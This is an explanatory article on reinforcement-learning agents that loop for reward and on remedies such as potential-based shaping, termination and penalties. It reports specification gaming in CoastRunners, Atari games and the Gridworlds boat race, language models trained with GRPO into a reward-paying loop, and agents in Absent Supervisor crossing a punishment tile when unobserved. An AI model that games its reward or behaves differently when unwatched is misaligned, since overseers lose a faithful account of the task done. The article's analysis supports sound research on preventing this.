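# Stopping reinforcement-learning agents from looping for reward: penalties, termination and retries

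## How an agent comes to prefer a loop to its task

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward stands in for the designer's intended task, such as winning a race or crossing a room. Some agents find a short cycle of actions that earns a small reward each time, and they repeat it indefinitely without completing the task. Researchers have known of such loops since the 1990s and have tried to prevent them by changing the reward, penalising repetition, stopping the agent early and giving it another attempt.

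The best-known loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, December 2016), a post from OpenAI, describes what happened when the company trained an agent to play it. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, though most people take its aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

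The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which many researchers call reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the specification, since the learning algorithm did its job, and they warn that a better algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one misses. They also describe the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that guides an agent towards its task. That description fits loosely,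 because OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward and added nothing to it.

Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies besides more careful reward design. The agent could learn from demonstrations by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. People could judge the agent's runs or share control with it, and a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward that favours finishing, since that is usually the aim of a race. They concede that this inference could go wrong. An agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor matter even when the stakes are much higher.

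Reward functions learned from human feedback have since produced loops too. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, discuss Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on such functions in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned function rewarded standing at the top of the ladder, which is a sign of progress, and the agent stayed there. In Private Eye, another agent shuffled left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and did not catch him. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) notes that the learned function in these experiments was frozen, so no new judgement could correct it once the agent had begun to exploit it. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed reward learned from feedback, but much weaker evidence about feedback that continues during training, which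 Krakovna and colleagues recommend as a correction.

### States, rewards and values

The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as the boat's position and the targets still standing. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it gives either one action for each state or a probability for each available action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single race.

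The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the first reward counts in full and the reward on step t is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹. Without discounting, any endless loop that gives a positive reward on each lap would have an infinite return, so two such loops could not be compared by their returns.

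The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. The agent has to estimate these values. Many learning methods do this by bootstrapping, which means using the agent's own value estimate in place of rewards it has not yet seen. After each move, the agent adjusts its estimate for the state it left towards the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the state it reached.

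Reinforcement learning normally assumes the Markov property, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines to mean that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. If the state holds no record of the past, an agent that loops back to a place for the hundredth time is in the same state as on its first visit, so its policy treats both visits alike.

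### A corridor with a side cell

In a small example, an agent starts in cell A at one end of a corridor, and the designer wants it to reach the goal at the other end, five steps away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Next to A is a side cell, from which the agent can only move back to A. Moving back gives a reward of 1, so the agent earns 1 for each two-step loop. No other move gives a reward.

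An agent that walks straight there receives its 10 on the fifth step, so its return is 10γ⁴. An agent that loops forever receives 1 on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, so its return is γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.95, looping forever is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.74, which is more than the goal's value of 10 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 8.15. With γ = 0.9 in the same corridor, the loop is worth about 4.74, which is less than the goal's value of about 6.56.

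| γ | Loop forever | One loop, then the goal | Straight to the goal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | Loop forever |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 6.21 | 6.56 | Straight to the goal |
| 0.95 | 9.74 | 8.30 | 8.15 | Loop forever |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 10.40 | 9.61 | Loop forever |

The middle column shows why the agent keeps looping instead of finishing its task after a few loops. If one loop before the goal beats no loop, then a second loop beats stopping after the first, because the agent is back in A and faces the same choice.

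Bootstrapping leads a learner to the same result step by step. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and that the agent has already learned the way to the goal, so its estimate for A is 8.15. When it tries the side cell, it receives a reward of 1 after two steps and is back at A, which it values at 8.15. The loop is therefore worth 0.95 + 0.95² × 8.15 ≈ 8.30, and the learner raises its estimate for A to that value. The next round raises it to 8.44, and further rounds bring it closer to 9.74. If γ is 0.9 instead, the first trial of the loop gives 6.21, which is less than the 6.56 for walking to the goal, so the agent keeps walking to the goal.

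Lowering γ makes the goal worth more than the loop only while γ stays between about 0.514 and 0.937. Below that range, the goal's reward is discounted so heavily that the loop is worth more again. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives 0.99 as the usual setting, at which the corridor's loop is worth five times its goal. The paper uses 0.9 for an agent that had to drive round a small track, and reports that the agent failed to learn the lap under heavier discounting. A designer who makes the agent short-sighted enough to ignore a loop may also make it too short-sighted for the task.

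Raising the reward for reaching the goal has a similar weakness. A reward of 12 is just enough to beat the loop at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to be about 52.

An agent can also settle into a loop because it found the loop first, even if the task is worth more. Suppose an untrained agent in the corridor picks at random between two moves, forward or into the side cell at A, and forward or back further along. It has a one-in-two chance of completing a loop in its first two steps, and a one-in-32 chance of taking the five forward steps in a row. Until it reaches the goal, its only reward comes from the loop, whatever the discount factor. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* cites reports of Atari agents in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that repeated a suboptimal route for a small recurring reward. Better exploration might have been enough for those agents. It would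 not help in the corridor at γ = 0.95, where an agent that knows every cell still does best by looping.

### Why the task so often loses

The agent can collect the corridor's reward of 10 only once, because the episode then ends, but it can collect the reward of 1 every time it returns to A. Marklund and colleagues found that the same imbalance was decisive in a model without discounting, where they score a policy by its average reward per step. The model has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε. The agent then enters an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to a final state, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

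With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the intended circuit earns about 0.19 per step, since the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. Suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by rewarding the intermediate state with +1, although its true reward is −1. The full circuit now earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so staying is the best policy under the altered reward. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result the model allows.

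Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens in their three-state model, for large enough M and small enough ε, even when the designer's reward includes only a small share of the intermediate state's value. The proof covers only that model, but they expect the same problem in larger environments where the agent can seldom revisit high-reward states and can easily revisit states that lead towards them. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short while. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the policy that earns the most reward may be to prompt short abstentions forever and never build up to the longer ones the patient needs.

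The layout of the environment matters as much as the list of rewards. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, observe that rewarding a player for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to get the player to follow it, unless the items reappear after collection. They think it unlikely that the CoastRunners agent would have learned to circle if the course had lacked the lagoon or if its targets had been placed slightly differently. The corridor example supports this. If the side cell gave its reward only once per episode, the best policy at γ = 0.95 would be to visit it once and then walk to the goal, for a return of 8.30. The detour would add two steps, but the agent would still complete the task.

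Dharna and colleagues collected other cases in which the source of reward was replenished. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles, a team of agents earned reward for damaging enemy units and their shields. One enemy race, the Protoss, has shields that regenerate. The agents learned to leave Protoss units alive, let their shields recover, and then shoot the shields down again. In a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game whose aim is to fetch an amulet from the depths and carry it back to the surface, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monster after monster for points. Rewarding agents only for completing NetHack would not have helped, because they complete it too rarely to learn from that reward.

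*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents with up to 14 billion parameters still looped for reward in the boat race, a small version of CoastRunners that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced.

### Four repairs

Designers who find such a loop have four main ways to deal with it. They can arrange the rewards so that a complete lap adds up to zero once discounting is included, as potential-based shaping does. They can penalise the agent each time it returns to a state already visited in the episode. They can end the episode when the agent repeats itself, so that the learner counts all later reward as zero. Or they can allow a retry, which puts the agent back at an earlier state or gives it a new attempt after a loop or a failure.

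## Paying loops, stuck loops and loops the designer wants

An agent's log may show the same few states repeating for three different reasons. The agent may be in a paying loop, which earns it at least as much reward as the intended behaviour, or in a stuck loop, which earns nothing but which its policy keeps choosing. The repetition may also be the task itself, such as driving laps of a track. A paying loop calls for changing the reward or the rules for ending an episode, while a stuck loop calls for changing the policy or what the agent can see and remember. Repetition that the task requires needs no fix, and suppressing it would stop the agent from doing the task.

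Counting repetitions does not distinguish the three kinds of loop. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing language-model agents, defines a cycle as a series of moves that leaves a state and returns to exactly that state, or a single action that changes nothing. It separates agents that use the return to try a new path from agents that repeat the old cycle without progress. But an agent driving a second lap of a track also repeats the old cycle, so applying the definition there requires a separate measure of progress.

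Simple thresholds have the same limitation. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, trained an agent on the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. They classed an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times, or if a check for repeated action patterns fired more than 20 times. This rule suits a game in which the player should keep reaching new places. But on a circular track of eight cells, a perfect driver visits every cell at least 12 times in 100 steps, so the same rule would class its laps as a fault.

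### Loops that pay

Before Mudireddy and Patibandla added their countermeasures, their agent paced between two tiles because movement earned a small positive reward even when it made no progress. The cause is visible in the log, where the reward rises on each round while the agent gets no further in the game.

A stranger loop appeared in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player jumps between platforms to complete levels. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with an evolution strategy, which makes several hundred random variations of a neural network, plays an episode with each, and moves the network towards an average of the highest scorers. One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped working on the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which gave the agent enough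 points for an extra life to replace the one it had lost. The agent then repeated the sequence.

The method uses no value estimates or discounting, so an agent can learn such a loop without the bootstrapping that drove the corridor example. Episode length mattered more, because the Q\*bert loop depends on episodes continuing after the agent loses a life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode run through several lives so that agents could learn strategies spanning them.

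To tell whether a loop is a paying loop, the designer needs to compare its reward with what the intended behaviour would have earned. OpenAI had such a comparison for CoastRunners, where the circling boat outscored human players. In the Atari game Seaquest, most of the runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues produced agents that dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right, hitting an enemy now and then, until they ran out of oxygen. They describe this as a local optimum, meaning a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best available. It scores far more than random play and is hard for the training method to leave. Better exploration could improve that agent, but, as in the corridor, it would not fix a true paying loop.

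### Loops that earn nothing

A stuck loop can arise because a policy that receives the same input tends to make the same choice. *VideoGameBench* (2025), a test in which models that process images and text play video games, ends a run when the screen has stayed exactly the same for more than 100 steps. The models see only the last 20 steps. Once all 20 show the same screen, the input contains no clue about how to get out, so the benchmark's designers considered escape unlikely.

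A longer memory does not always help. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, describes it playing Pokémon. When the record of past play grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), the agent tended to repeat actions from that record instead of making new plans. The report calls this anecdotal.

Some noise in an agent's observations may help break a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language-model agent with moderately noisy observations repeated fewer action sequences and succeeded more often, which fits the idea that identical inputs sustain loops. Across conditions, the share of trials with loops and the success rate had a correlation of −0.69, though this does not show that the loops caused the failures.

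Random actions offer a more direct test. If a few of them free the agent and it resumes the task, the policy was at fault. If they free it but it immediately returns to the loop, the loop probably gives it reward. Sometimes random actions do not free the agent. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, removed the usual time limit from Atari games and found that BattleZone consistently reached a point where the game neither ended nor gave any reward, even after more than 20 hours of random actions. The cause was a bug in the emulator, the program that runs the games, so no change to the policy could have fixed it.

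Toromanoff and colleagues recommended stopping a game after five minutes without reward, instead of setting a short limit on total playing time. Their rule stops games stuck in the BattleZone bug but lets a capable agent keep playing Atlantis or Enduro, where it never loses and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. The rule would also let the CoastRunners boat circle forever, because the boat hits targets on every lap. It therefore detects stuck loops but cannot distinguish a paying loop from good play.

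An agent that earns zero reward may still be choosing the best of the actions it has tried. In Tennis and Pitfall, random exploration brings far more negative reward than positive, so agents learn to do nothing. In Tennis, they may avoid serving. A competent player would earn more than zero, so these agents need to learn to play well. Merely pushing them out of their idle state would bring back the losses that led them to stand still.

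In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a small language model that called external tools kept repeating calls that had just failed. One repair to the policy, a ban on generating the same call again, cut exact repeats from 31 to 8 percent and the share of runs with loops from 29 to 12 percent, but the model did not complete more tasks. In 18 percent of its actions, it wrote prose where the system expected a tool call, which a ban on repetition cannot correct.

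*DeLoop* (2026) changes the model itself. When an agent repeats an action and later recovers in the same run, the method trains the model to prefer the action that led to recovery. It uses no rewards, and its only labels come from a rule that detects exact repeats. This suits a stuck loop, where the agent's own later behaviour provides a better action. An agent still learning from the old reward would have a reason to return to a paying loop.

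### A track on which laps and loops earn the same

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind designed the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* so that reward alone does not distinguish the loop the designer wants from one that exploits the reward. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the middle cell of each side holds an arrow that points clockwise. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow tile clockwise gives 3.

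A lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. The agent can also step onto one arrow tile and back, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 in two steps. Both loops average 0.5 per step.

The two policies match in the order of their rewards as well as in their averages. A driver receives 2 on entering an arrow tile, −1 on moving to the next corner, 2 on entering the next arrow tile, and so on. An agent going back and forth also receives 2, −1, 2, −1. With any discount factor γ below 1, both policies have a return of (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²) if they run forever. In the corridor, a designer could choose γ so that reaching the goal had a higher return than looping, but here the two returns are equal for every γ. *AI Safety Gridworlds* acknowledges in a comment in its code that "other solutions get the same reward" as driving round the track.

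The hidden reward does separate clockwise laps from going back and forth. In the code, each clockwise step scores 1 and every other step, including a bump against a wall, scores −1. Laps therefore score 1 per step, while going back and forth scores 0 overall.

In 2017 Leike and colleagues trained two standard learners on the track for a million steps each. Rainbow estimates the value of every action, and A2C adjusts the policy directly, using a value estimate. Both reached a high observed reward, but they dithered instead of completing the race. The plotted results average the best 15 of 20 runs for each learner. Laps earned just as much reward, so the result does not show that either learner preferred dithering. A likely explanation is that they discovered dithering first. Once a learner has raised its value estimates for the first corner and the first arrow tile, going back takes it to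 a cell it already values, while going on takes it to one it has rarely visited.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test is unfair, because the agent cannot know that stepping back and forth is wrong. They reply that designers do make such mistakes in their rewards, and that an agent should follow the spirit of its objective. The code strengthens the objection, because it gives all four arrows the same number when it converts the grid into numbers for the learner. An agent that reads only those numbers cannot tell which way the arrows point.

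### Language models on the same track

When a language model is given the track as text, its input includes the arrows, and it may have learned in earlier training what arrows on a circuit usually mean. Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They gave four models the grid, the four possible moves, and the last four observations and actions. The prompt did not mention a goal or a reward. Each model played 100 episodes of 50 steps.

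The table sets their results beside the scores of three fixed behaviours, calculated from the rules above.

| Behaviour or model, 50 steps | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 |
| Back and forth over one arrow tile (calculated) | 25 | 0 |
| Pushing against a wall (calculated) | −50 | −50 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
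| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps almost without error. Çağatan and Zhao list the maximum observed reward as about 50, which is correct for the original 100-step episodes. No policy can earn more than 25 in 50 steps, so this model came close to the maximum on both scores.

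GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two cells. Çağatan and Zhao present this as an exploit, but the model had never seen a reward on this track, so it cannot have learned there that the loop earned reward. Its scores also do not match a pure exploit. A hidden reward of 12.66 means it took at least that many more clockwise steps than anticlockwise ones, or over a lap and a half in an average episode. In the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the loop began only after step 36. The model then noted in its written reasoning that it had been oscillating, but it continued. This looks more like a stuck loop that happened to collect reward. With a larger reasoning budget, the model's hidden reward rose to 21.2, still less than half that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

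Qwen3-235B-Instruct did worse. Çağatan and Zhao describe its behaviour as a clear exploit too, but it was losing reward, so this was not a paying loop. Its observed reward was −19.94, when simple back-and-forth would have earned 25, which implies that it entered an arrow tile in the right direction only about ten times in 50 steps.

Telling the model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96 and its observed reward by almost 27. An instruction that improves both scores has mostly corrected confusion about the task. Letting the model write longer responses without telling it the goal did not help, and its hidden reward was −10.2.

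### What training on the reward added

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to increase the observed reward. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The method runs several episodes from the same starting point and compares their returns. Each episode receives an advantage, a number that says how far it did better or worse than its group:

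advantage = (return of the episode − average return of the group) / standard deviation of the group's returns

Training makes actions more likely if their episode had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. GRPO uses the group average instead of a learned value estimate, so it does not bootstrap.

The experiments used groups of four episodes. Suppose the model wanders in three episodes, earning −20, −14 and −8, and in the fourth goes back and forth almost without a mistake, earning 22. The average is −5, and the advantages are about −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and 1.67. The model therefore learns to go back and forth more often. In the next groups, more episodes contain the loop, and any episode in which the model tries something else and makes a few mistakes falls below the average.

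The trained models followed this pattern. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of −24.20 and a hidden reward of −23.08, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower on both. After training, both earned an observed reward of about 22, close to the maximum of 25, and a hidden reward near 0. The smaller models converged on the same loop. Çağatan and Zhao lacked the computing power to train the largest model until it fully converged, so its final policy is less certain.

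This is a paying loop, even though it involves the same two cells as GPT-5-mini's loop. The training reward reinforced it, and the observed score rose by more than 45 points while the models learned it. The training history distinguishes the two cases, but a log of moves does not contain that history.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they found the loop at once, and GRPO reinforced it before any model had sampled a policy of driving laps. The difference in difficulty probably contributed too. Going back and forth takes two alternating moves, whereas a lap takes the right choice in each of eight cells, and a model that hits a wall on the way earns less than one that loops cleanly.

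But exploration cannot be the whole explanation. Çağatan and Zhao call driving laps the globally optimal strategy, which is true only under the hidden reward. If a group had contained one episode of perfect laps and one of perfect back-and-forth, both would have earned 25 and received the same advantage. If all four episodes had earned 25, every advantage would have been zero, whatever the mix of laps and back-and-forth. So even if the model had sampled laps, GRPO would not have reinforced them more than driving back and forth.

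### Which fixes the experiments tested

Çağatan and Zhao report that the failures persisted despite larger models, finer credit assignment, prompts that encourage exploration, longer histories and entropy bonuses. They did not test all of these on the boat race. Several results come from Absent Supervisor, a grid in which a short path crosses a punishment tile. The agent is punished for crossing the tile only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward counts the punishment every time.

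| Attempted fix | Environments with reported results | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters | Boat race and three others | The boat-race loop appeared at every size |
| Comparing single steps taken from the same state (GiGPO) | Absent Supervisor, Island Navigation | Same outcome as GRPO |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | Absent Supervisor | More exploration at first, then the same shortcut |
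| History of 10 steps instead of 2 | Absent Supervisor | Same shortcut |
| Entropy bonus, which rewards more random choices | All four | No improvement in the boat race at a low setting, incoherent output at a high one |
| Stating the goal, without training | Boat race | Large improvement, but still well short of full laps |

GiGPO is meant to fix a weakness in GRPO, which gives every step of an episode the same advantage, so an episode that completes most of a lap and one that loops from the start can receive similar credit. But there is little reason to expect that finer credit would have helped in the boat race. From an arrow tile, going on and going back both incur a penalty of 1, and both leave the agent one step from another reward of 3. Comparing single steps therefore produces the same tie as comparing whole episodes.

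The Absent Supervisor results do not carry over directly to the boat race either, because there a model has no reason to prefer one option over the other. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe path when the supervisor is away, so a model that explores both has a reason to choose the shortcut.

None of the training fixes in the table changed the observed reward, although a small change would break the tie. If c were subtracted from the reward for each anticlockwise step, perfect laps would still earn 0.5 per step, while going back and forth would earn (1 − c)/2, which is less for any positive c. Exploration could then lead the agent to a higher reward if it discovered laps, although a very small c would give it only a weak signal.

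## Rewards that cancel out around a cycle

Penalising the agent for moving backwards could break the boat race's tie. The lack of such a penalty led to a well-known loop in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal 1,000 metres away. The agent had to learn to balance and to steer for the goal at the same time, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal. They did not penalise riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function favoured this. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

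Suppose the agent earned one point for each metre the bicycle moved closer to the goal. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle would move about 40 metres closer on one half and about 40 metres away on the other. If moving away carried no penalty, each lap would earn about 40 points. After 25 laps, the agent would have earned as much as by riding all the way to the goal, without ending up any closer to it.

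A soccer robot usually credited to David Andre and Astro Teller had a similar fault. It earned reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, so it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Researchers mostly retell this case as an anecdote, so it illustrates the fault but isn't evidence of how common the fault was.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to the form of the added reward, and proved that another form avoids them. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could rise as the distance to the goal falls. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

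F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Klassen illustrates it with a row of four states leading to a goal, without discounting. Each move along the row earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can earn an unlimited amount by going back and forth. If the four states instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the step forward still earns an extra 3, but the step back loses an extra 3. The pair of moves now earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

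*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potential-based shaping with direct shaping, which rewards the agent at every step with the score of its current state. An agent can collect direct rewards by standing still, as the Montezuma's Revenge agent did at the top of its ladder. Under potential-based shaping, the reward for standing still is γΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is zero if γ is 1 and slightly negative if γ is below 1 and the potential is positive.

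### Why no loop can gain

Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. After discounting, the first three steps add these amounts to the return:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. Only the two ends of the path remain:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

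On a path that continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every such path from s₀ then receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), however many loops it contains. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this derivation to show that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged whatever the environment's transition rules. Shaping also preserves the ranking of all other policies (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), so the guarantee is useful even for an agent that never reaches the best policy.

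The corridor shows how the rewards cancel. Suppose the task's only reward is the 10 for reaching the goal, and the 1 for moving from the side cell back to A is a misguided hint added by the designer. With γ = 0.95, the designer can turn the hint into potential-based shaping by giving A a potential of 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 and every other cell a potential of 0. Moving back to A still gives a reward of 0.95 × 1.05 ≈ 1, but leaving A in either direction now gives a reward of −1.05.

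One loop from A therefore adds −1.05 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ −0.10, and looping forever adds −1.05 in total. Walking straight to the goal also adds −1.05, which lowers its return from 8.15 to 7.09. The gap between looping and walking is still 8.15, the same as without the hint.

A lap of L steps from state s adds (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) in shaping reward, which is slightly positive if Φ(s) is negative. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) therefore corrects the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. The agent still gains nothing overall from the lap, because the lap delays all the shaping reward due from s onward, and this delay reduces that reward's value by exactly the amount the lap added.

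The γ in the formula is needed for the same reason. Suppose the designer used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, and the agent moved to a state with a potential one point higher and then back. With γ = 0.95, it would gain 1 on the first step and lose only 0.95 on the second, because the later loss is discounted. Each lap would earn 0.05, giving the agent a reason to keep looping.

### When another form is safe

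Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only potential-based added rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In the corridor, for example, an added reward of 1 for leaving the side cell, with no penalty for leaving A, makes looping the best policy at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.9, walking to the goal remains best, but the designer can know this only by working out the returns.

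Earlier proofs that added rewards must be potential-based relied on environments built to make other forms fail. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) used linear programming to derive the same requirement, and observed that a designer who uses another form has to fit it to the environment's transition probabilities. Potential-based shaping therefore suits a designer who cannot check the environment for loops in advance.

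Sometimes the designer already has a useful bonus that is not potential-based. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues for converting any such reward into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the added reward during training until it has no influence. A loop may then earn the agent extra reward early in training but not at the end.

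Even without this conversion, potentials that depend on the action can shift the values of actions in the same state by different amounts. The agent therefore has to add the potential back before it compares actions, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains.

### Shaping as a starting estimate

Many learners store a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action there. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward in addition to the task's reward. The other receives only the task's reward but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for each state s. Wiewiora proved that if both learners have the same experiences, they change their Q-values by the same amount at every update.

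In the corridor with the balanced hint, suppose the shaped learner starts with Q-values of zero. When it first moves from the side cell to A, it receives 1 and adjusts its estimate for that move towards 1. The other learner starts with Q-values of 1.05 at A and receives nothing for the move, but it adjusts its estimate towards 0.95 × 1.05, which is also 1.

Within each state, the second learner's Q-values are all higher by Φ(s), so the differences between actions are the same for both learners. Most learners choose actions by these differences, so they behave identically under the two arrangements.

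The potential thus works as a starting estimate that experience corrects, but it can still slow learning badly. Wiewiora warns that if the initial Q-values are too low, a learner may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, the time grows only polynomially. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective, even though it doesn't change the designer's preferences between states.

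The equivalence holds exactly for learners that store a separate Q-value for every state and action. Bahrpeyma cautions against applying it without caveats to neural networks or to policies that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values.

### The potential at the end of an episode

When an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. It depends on where the agent finished, so it can change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

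Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but the same problem can then arise one step before the end. Setting the potential to zero in any state where an episode ends solves it. An agent that has collected shaping reward by moving to a high-potential state then loses that reward on the final step, and an agent that has moved to a low-potential state recovers its losses. The total shaping reward is therefore −Φ(s₀) in every episode.

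Under this rule, if a task gives a reward only for reaching its goal, every failed episode from the same start has the same shaped return, whether the agent nearly reached the goal or never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out this drawback and leaves the final potentials unchanged, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

GRPO, the method used to train language models on the boat race, compares the returns of whole episodes. If all the episodes in a group start in the same state and the method uses the same γ throughout, shaping with a final potential of zero adds the same number to each return and to the group's average. The advantages therefore stay the same, and the shaping has no effect on training.

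### Loops in the task's own reward

Potential-based shaping makes an added reward harmless, but it does not remove a loop that earns the task's own reward. If the reward of 1 for leaving the side cell is part of the corridor's task, the return at γ = 0.95 is 9.74 for looping forever and 8.15 for walking to the goal. Shaping with any potential subtracts Φ(A) from both returns, so looping still has the higher one.

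Whether the method could fix CoastRunners depends on how the points for targets are classified. OpenAI treated them as the task's own reward, while Krakovna and colleagues described them as shaping. If they are the task's reward, adding a potential for progress round the course doesn't change the advantage of circling over finishing. If they are shaping, the designer can delete them, reward finishing, and add the potential to guide the boat towards the line. Circling would then bring no net reward over time. But deleting the points would be enough to remove the loop, and the potential would only make the race easier to learn.

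In the boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, potential-based shaping cannot break the tie between driving laps and driving back and forth. The two have equal returns, and the potential adds the same amount to both. A lap also ends where it began, so no potential attached to the cells can favour one direction round the ring. The penalty of c for each anticlockwise step works because it is not potential-based. Without discounting, it adds nothing to the return from a clockwise lap and −8c to the return from an anticlockwise one.

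### Paying for each target once

A designer can also reward the agent for each target only the first time the agent hits it. The total reward from targets then has a fixed limit, so the agent can't keep collecting it by looping. For the reward to depend only on the current state and action, the state has to record which targets the agent has already hit.

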